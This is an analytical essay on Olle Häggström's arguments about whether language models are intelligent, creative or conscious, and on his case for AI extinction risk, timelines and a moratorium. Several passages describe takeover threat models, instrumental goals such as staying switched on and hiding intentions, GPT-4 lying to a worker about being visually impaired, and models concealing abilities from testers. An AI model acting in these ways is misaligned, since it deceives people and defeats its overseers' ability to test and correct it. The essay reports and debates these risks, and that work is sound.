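The Big Bang example works well against anyone who thinks we must have encountered a thing to think about it. The appeal to Kant is weaker, because the critic can grant that our access to the world is indirect and still argue that perception responds to it. If someone moves the chair, the light reaching Häggström changes, and if he misjudges where it is and tries to sit down, he will discover his mistake. A text records only what its writer observed and found worth mentioning. People write about black sheep more often than white ones, for instance, though most sheep are white, and a model that learns only from text can't check what it has read against actual sheep.

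So the two cases do differ, though it's less clear that intelligence depends on the difference. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers of his language could tell them apart. An LLM's words might refer to things in the same way, through human speakers who can identify them. A critic can answer that Putnam intended to use the word as botanists do, and that nobody has shown that an LLM has such an intention.

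Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim to have a counterexample to Bender and Koller. They trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that they could align the models' internal representations of the game with up to 99% accuracy, without using any matched examples. This is good evidence that quite different models learn the same board layout from the moves alone. But Othello moves completely determine the board, while English sentences don't completely determine the things they describe, such as sheep. Two models' representations of the layout could also match perfectly without either model being able to find a real Othello board in a room.

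The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguishes the ability to connect words with other words, as in giving definitions and drawing inferences, from the ability to connect words with things, as in recognising or fetching a hammer. A text-only model can be very good at the first and hopeless at the second, like someone who knows all about wines but only from books. It would be odd to say that such a person has no intelligence.

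Many current models aren't limited to text. Training on images helps a model recognise a chair, although photographs on the web are also records that people chose to make. The ability to act makes a bigger difference, because the model can then observe the results. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a model trained on web images, text and robot data that turns camera pictures and instructions into movements of a robot arm. If the arm misses an object, the next picture shows the miss. Even a chatbot that runs its own code gets an error message when the code is wrong, and no human wrote that message in response to a similar question. The objection from grounding therefore applies at most to a shrinking class of models.

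### Creativity

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, might one day compose music. But she said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Any credit for creativity would therefore belong to the programmer.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace's argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. Häggström applies this to himself, arguing that his genes, upbringing and education caused everything in his paper, so by Lovelace's reasoning he deserves no credit for any originality in it. He concludes that her idea of creativity must be wrong and adopts the definition he finds in Turing, that someone is creative if they produce something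 nobody else had anticipated.

Turing remarked that machines often took him by surprise, and admitted that this was largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. Producing something nobody anticipated is far too weak a definition of creativity, since a program that prints 300 random digits meets it, and so does a program with a bug. It is also too strict, since Srinivasa Ramanujan was surely being creative when he rediscovered theorems that were already in European books. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about creativity and computers, asked for ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, where "new" can mean new to the person who has them. Her definition excludes the random digits and includes Ramanujan's rediscoveries.

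Mathematics suits the stricter definition because a proof is either correct or incorrect. In his May 2026 post *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Häggström recalls suggesting on a panel in March 2023 that an AI might write a passable mathematics PhD dissertation within a couple of years. A computer science professor in the audience found this preposterous, and two years later it hadn't happened. But on 8 May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had taken less than two hours to find a result that would make a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics thesis. The model had relied heavily on the ideas of a student, Isaac Rajagopal.

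Gowers also remarked that when an LLM's argument looks clever, it often turns out to have precedents, so one can still take comfort in thinking that LLMs only combine existing knowledge. He added that quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics does the same. Gowers, who has spent decades judging human proofs, is making Häggström's parity argument here.

Much bigger results followed. In July, Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new theorem about the zeta function on the way. Anthropic described the theorem as an unintended by-product of the request. Unlike random digits, the theorem has value. The paper presenting the theorem names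 Claude (2026) as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also shared millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. He said he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", so it was joint work, and a sceptic can say that Alpöge made the crucial choices. That is harder to say of the August theorem, because the paper credits the argument itself to Claude.

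Lovelace's answer, that the programmer deserves the credit, no longer fits. In *Transformation*, Kakaes describes how mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents that found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. People argued over who deserved the credit, because a long research programme had made the proof possible. Mathematicians also argue this way about work by humans.

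The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) instead regards theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. A 250,000-page proof does leave people with much still to understand. But his view concerns the purpose of mathematics, and someone who finds a correct proof that nobody else can follow has still been creative.

### Consciousness

Häggström gives two replies to the objection that LLMs aren't intelligent because they aren't conscious. Intelligence is about what a system can do, while consciousness is about whether it feels like anything to be that system, so a system could in principle have either without the other. And even if intelligence did require consciousness, we don't know that LLMs lack it.

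Critics who follow John Searle will say that the first reply succeeds only because of how it defines intelligence, since they take intelligence to include real understanding, with conscious experience behind it. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, suggests a way around the dispute. We can't observe understanding in other people. We attribute it to them because doing so lets us predict their behaviour without knowing what goes on in their brains, and we could ask when the same attribution becomes useful for LLMs. This works well for understanding as an ability, but it doesn't help with experience, because the attribution could be just as useful for predicting a system that experiences nothing.

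Häggström usually stays out of debates on AI consciousness, partly because they encourage the mistaken idea that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. He made an exception on 5 May 2026, after the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay on his conversations with Claude, which he called Claudia. Dawkins leaned heavily towards thinking Claude was conscious, and many people mocked him for it.

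Gary Marcus accused Dawkins of "the amateur sin of conflating intelligence and consciousness". Häggström concedes that Marcus has a point, because Dawkins treats the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by typed conversation, as a test of consciousness. Turing didn't mean it that way. But he also observed that we have no better evidence that other people think. If you can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, the same is true of a person. Rather than argue the point, people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Dawkins extends this convention to Claude. Häggström considers the belief that other people are conscious more than politeness, and calls it a leap of faith.

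The usual objection is that other people's brains resemble mine and an LLM doesn't. Häggström answers that each of us knows of exactly one conscious being, and we can't infer from a sample of one which other things are conscious. He had used the same argument against the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who thought a theory of consciousness had to be neurobiological. Brains are neurobiological objects, but they are also material objects and computing devices. If we generalise from the first description, only creatures with nervous systems are conscious, but if we generalise from one of the others, all matter might be, or any suitable computer.

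Häggström's list of things that might or might not be conscious runs from the actress Alicia Vikander through ants and LLMs to coffee cups and the square root of two, and he comments that we just don't know. As a professor of statistics, he ought to say more than that, because having only one observation doesn't make every hypothesis equally likely. In the 2023 paper he himself called it highly plausible that other humans are conscious, because their brains are so similar to his. If that similarity makes Vikander more likely to be conscious, the lack of it should make Claude less likely to be, though nobody knows by how much.

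Another weakness of Dawkins's evidence is that Claude learned to talk from text in which conscious people describe their feelings, so we would expect it to talk like them whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. It doesn't arise when a dog yelps, because the dog isn't copying what people have written about pain. The problem makes conversation much weaker evidence of consciousness than of intelligence, because a system can imitate a report of pain without being in pain, but it can't prove a theorem by imitation.

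The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a better case against conscious LLMs than Marcus does. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he questions the assumption that consciousness is a kind of computation that any suitable hardware could run. We can separate a program from the computer it runs on, but what a brain cell does depends on what it is made of and how it keeps itself alive. Seth also thinks that our most basic feelings come from the brain constantly predicting and regulating the body, including its heartbeat and temperature. An LLM has no body to regulate, and simulating one might not make it conscious, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

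Unlike the argument Häggström attributes to Pigliucci, Seth's argument gives reasons for thinking that the biology matters. It doesn't settle the question, since we connect feeling with staying alive by thinking only of animals, and Seth doesn't claim certainty. One reader of Häggström's post considered magpies conscious but not ants or LLMs. The same reader would count intelligent aliens as conscious, even mechanical ones, and admitted that this seemed inconsistent.

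Seth agrees with Häggström that we tend to conflate intelligence and consciousness because they occur together in us. Dawkins noticed that if Claude is intelligent but feels nothing, it is puzzling that evolution made us conscious. That is a problem for biologists, and it gives no reason to think that Claude is unintelligent. Seth's theory doesn't give one either, even if it is entirely correct.

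## What does he conclude about AGI timelines and risk?

The eight replies don't settle whether language models will stall below human level, and Häggström concludes from them only that we should take the prospect of continued rapid progress seriously. He also thinks there is a real risk that AI will wipe out humanity. The replies alone don't support that claim, so he has to address how capable machines could become, how soon, and what goals they might have.

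### Three premises

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the premises he needs:

- (1a) It is possible to build a machine that is vastly better than a human at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world.
- (1b) People could build it in the not-too-distant future.
- (2) Unless developers make sure that its goals fit human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

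If all three are true, developers who keep building more capable AI without solving the problem in (2), known as AI alignment, risk a conflict that humanity could lose.

For (1a), he argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible brain. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also use the brain as a template. The argument assumes that intelligence is a kind of information processing that doesn't require living tissue. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses his parity argument here, but (1a) requires much more than parity with humans. Evolution's failure to reach the maximum implies that intelligence can exceed ours, but doesn't show by how much.

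Premise (2) rests on two ideas from earlier writers. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that an intelligent AI will pursue certain subgoals whatever its final goal, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and hiding its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström admits that this framework isn't a mathematical theorem. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. He replied that they were conflating facts with values, since the AI could know what we think is wrong without caring.

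In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, a post from May 2026, Häggström doesn't entirely rule out that morality could save humanity. He says this might work if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover it, it compels such a being to act on it, and it favours humans. Even if each of these conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 6%.

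None of the premises involves consciousness or malice. A chess program doesn't have to feel anything, or hate its opponent, to take a queen. Häggström thinks it fairly unlikely that a superintelligent AI would wish us ill. He worries more about one whose goals have nothing to do with us, and likes to quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research, who wrote that such an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

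### What a text-only system could do

Häggström argues that a program that only writes text could still threaten people, because it could get others to act for it by persuasion, payment or threats. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), an afterword to his book on AI, Häggström (2023) collects some early cases. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and suffering, and put it in touch with a lawyer. In a test before the release of GPT-4, the model offered a person money to help it get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the person jokingly asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired.

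Häggström calls such cases mostly isolated and harmless. They show that text can move people to act, but they are weak evidence that a model could do it on the scale a takeover would require. He fears that a later model will cross a threshold and start to deceive systematically. In any case, the objection applies to fewer and fewer systems, because developers now give their models tools and internet access.

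In his 2025 lecture in Lund, Häggström described a slower way for humans to lose control, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Organisations take people out of decisions because AI does better without them, and companies that refuse go out of business. He cited a study in *Nature* in which doctors who used an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. This scenario hardly depends on premise (2), since every machine involved could be doing what its owner asked.

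### From decades to years

Häggström considers (1b) "much more open to reasonable debate" than (1a), and his own view of it has changed most. In 2016 he was thinking in decades. He says his estimates began to shrink around 2019, though his 2021 book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines") still allowed that AGI might take a century or more. He began to take "years, not decades" seriously after meeting Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, in early 2023.

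In the afterword, written that September, Häggström was still very uncertain, but he now gave early dates much more probability. He wrote that the decisive breakthrough could well come before 2030, although it was still quite reasonable to think that obstacles would delay it until the 2030s, the 2040s or later.

He relied partly on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 her median estimate was 2050, and two years later it was 2040. Models had kept improving as they got larger, with no sign of slowing down, and each success attracted more money for the next one. Häggström also stressed that AI can help with AI research, and that a company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher but can't copy a human one.

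He also noticed that people's timelines got shorter the closer they were to the San Francisco labs. He didn't think following expert opinion was a satisfactory way to forecast, and he was right to be wary. People at the labs know things outsiders don't, but they also have unusually strong reasons to believe in what they are building.

### Sumpter and *Göteborgs-Posten*

The mathematician David Sumpter has been arguing with Häggström about this since at least 2013, when Sumpter wrote a guest post on Häggström's blog calling the idea of an "intelligence explosion" nonsense. Häggström replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013) that Sumpter's argument was wrong, but added that he wasn't trying to show such an explosion was likely.

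They discussed it again in January 2023. *Artificial general intelligence and scientific reasoning* (Häggström, 2023) records the exchange, in which Sumpter says that the future is highly uncertain and that "no-one has presented any evidence that AGI is on its way". Häggström gives him two options, either that AGI is attainable within 100 years or that human cognition has some "secret sauce" that makes it unattainable for that long.

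AGI could also just be very hard to build. Physicists have understood the basics of nuclear fusion since before 1950, and nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station, even though no secret ingredient is missing. But Sumpter's position also has a problem, because if the future really is highly uncertain, he can't be confident that AGI is far off.

The argument moved to the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* the next month. On 18 February Häggström published an article headlined "Leading AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity's survival". Six days later Sumpter and two computer scientists, Devdatt Dubhashi and Moa Johansson, replied under the headline "Don't spread scare propaganda about artificial intelligence".

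Johansson called ChatGPT impressive but "nowhere near general intelligence" in *AI*, a GU Journal article based on interviews with her and Häggström that spring. She said it works well because it learned from enormous amounts of text and from many people, usually in low-wage countries, who rated its answers. She added that scaling up a neural network doesn't guarantee superintelligence, and that there is no scientific evidence that language models want to take our place. She would rather see attention go to disinformation, scams and energy use.

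Häggström agrees that scaling guarantees nothing, so their disagreement must lie elsewhere. The "nowhere near" claim was bolder, and it is hard to defend after the theorems that AI proved in 2026. Her remark about what the models want is a fairer challenge, because in 2023 the support for premise (2) was mostly theoretical. By 2025 Häggström could also cite laboratory experiments in which models behaved in ways their developers had tried to prevent.

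His main complaint about the reply in *Göteborgs-Posten* was that it misquoted his timeline. He had written that more and more observers regarded 10 to 20 years as a fully possible timetable for AGI. Häggström pointed out that his critics had changed "possible" to "will happen" and presented other people's view as his own. They also said he predicted a "self-improving, conscious and malicious" AGI, although his article never mentioned consciousness and his whole aim was to prevent a disaster.

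He was right to complain, but about five weeks later he gave GU Journal a shorter timeline than the one he had objected to. He said AGI might be 20 to 30 years away but would most likely arrive "within a decade or even next year".

### One hour, doubling every seven months

In Lund in May 2025, Häggström had better data to offer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured the length of the software tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert needs. It had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months on average. If that continued, the length after *t* months would be

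*L*(*t*) = 1 hour × 2^(*t*/7).

December 2026 is 21 months after March 2025, which makes three doublings and gives 8 hours, or a full working day.

Models have improved faster than the formula predicts. METR's first estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, while the formula gives about 3 hours for that date. Häggström had said in Lund that progress since 2024 seemed to be faster than the long-run trend, and so far he has been right.

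That estimate is very rough, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The figures also refer to tasks that a model completes half the time. For the best model of March 2025, requiring 80% success cut the task length from an hour to about 15 minutes. And the tasks have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, while a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing.

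Longer extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which would take until the summer of 2029 at seven months per doubling, or the summer of 2027 at four. Häggström grants that all such growth curves flatten out eventually, but he sees no strong reason to expect it soon.

The METR trend was one basis for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four others that Häggström called the best detailed forecast so far. In it, AI matches the best human AI developers in 2027. AI companies put hundreds of thousands of copies or more to work and reach superintelligence within months. The scenario has two endings, and in one, humanity is extinct by 2030. According to Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the group behind the scenario predicted in November 2026 that an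 AI able to match a lab's employees would arrive in 2027.

### The trouble with "AGI"

By then Häggström had lost patience with the term AGI. He already had two objections to it in 2023. One was that GPT-4 had too many weaknesses to count as AGI but was far too versatile to count as "narrow" AI, so the line between the two had blurred. The other was that if AGI is defined as having every human ability, people are tempted to find one silly failure and conclude that AI is harmless. His favourite example of such a failure was a camera system that was meant to follow the ball in a football match but followed the linesman's bald head.

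In Lund he said the term "AGI" now causes more confusion than clarity, and that he was partly to blame for its overuse. He thinks the important question is when AI will become better than humans at enough of the skills that matter for taking power. Language and programming probably matter a lot, and he doesn't think an AI has to be able to tie a shoelace first.

A 2026 commentary in *Nature* indirectly supports Häggström's view. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued that by reasonable standards we already have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Like Häggström, they asked for fair comparisons between machines and people. If they are right, AGI arrived without anyone losing control of the world, so its arrival was a poor marker for the danger he has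 in mind. If they are wrong, the term still has a problem, because experts can't agree on whether AGI has arrived.

### Why he wants a brake

In *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström advised readers who wanted to stop AI development to drop the idea, because the incentives were so strong that a halt was "highly unrealistic". In *More on OpenAI and the race towards the AI precipice*, Häggström (2023) quoted this passage and called it misguided. He still thought that slowing AI down would be precarious, given the international race. But he now considered the risks so alarming, and the technical solutions so uncertain, that we should no longer rule out using regulation to buy time.

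That same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told GU Journal that a pause wasn't enough and that he supported Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite international ban.

In the 2025 essay, Häggström makes his ethical argument by imagining a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks OpenAI's Sam Altman had even more reason for restraint over GPT-5, because he was risking eight billion lives and had asked hardly any of those people. Häggström wants well-informed voters to decide democratically. He doesn't require everyone's consent, since that would give each person a veto over any large project.

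The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström won't name his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He also warns against applying 2% to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. In practice the risks would not be fully independent, because whatever made one model safe might also make the next one safe, so the total risk would grow more slowly.

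He doesn't calculate his double-digit figure from anything. He argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small. He says their current tests can't do this, because a model clever enough to be dangerous might also be able to hide its abilities from the testers. His demand is reasonable, but we can't use it to determine whether the risk is 10% or 60%.

In the May 2026 post, Häggström sorts the ways humanity might survive into three groups. A technical obstacle might stop AI before it can overpower us. Alignment might turn out to be easy. Or we might halt the race with a moratorium. He concludes that people who oppose a moratorium must be putting a lot of trust in the first two, and asks them to say how much.

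His question can be put into numbers. Someone who gives each of the first two a 40% chance, and considers them independent, should give a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance that both fail. To get below Aaronson's 2%, that person would have to give each a chance of more than about 86%.

The weak point is that a moratorium also has downsides and might not work. A person could be quite worried about AI and still oppose one, for example because they expect it to hand the lead to less careful developers. Häggström mentions opponents who consider a moratorium impossible, but he dismisses their view as "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". His own advice in 2021 was close to that view. In Lund he said that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, made it difficult to slow development, and that the international climate had got worse. So he still thinks stopping would be difficult,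 but he now believes that not stopping is more dangerous than he used to think.

### The *Svenska Dagbladet* survey

On 11 November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published answers from about 50 researchers whom the reporter Henning Eklund had asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. The answers varied widely. In *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*, a post on whether mathematicians take AI risk more seriously than other people do, Häggström (2026) reports that the three highest came from mathematicians at Chalmers: Torbjörn Lundh, Johan Wästlund and himself.

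A high estimate of the risk is less eccentric than it may sound. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%.

At the other end, Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero because, as Eklund reported it, nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can intentionally get around safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways that people can't control. Häggström found this bizarre given what had come out about that summer's Hugging Face incident. He added that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise were true. His example was that nobody had clearly shown that IFK Göteborg could beat Hammarby the following Monday, but that didn't make the probability of a win zero. This second argument refutes an answer of exactly zero, but not an answer of 1%.

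Eklund asked the three mathematicians why their answers were so high. Häggström suggested that the real puzzle was why computer scientists' answers were so low, and blamed the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. He thinks that speculating about future AI then became taboo, and that the taboo has outlived the people who created it, above all in computer science departments. Anyone who refuses to discuss AI more advanced than today's will easily assume that progress is about to stop.

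He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and there is some evidence against him. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, which would be surprising in a field with a strong taboo. Even if he is right about where the sceptics' opinion comes from, that wouldn't show that the opinion is wrong.

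Wästlund credited a mathematical way of thinking. At school in the 1980s he wrote a short program that played five-in-a-row by giving each empty square a score. It never looked ahead, yet to him and his classmates it seemed to plan and want to win, and the experience made him reluctant to set limits on what simple computations can do. He also said he couldn't rule out that the three colleagues had influenced one another, though they seldom meet in the coffee room.
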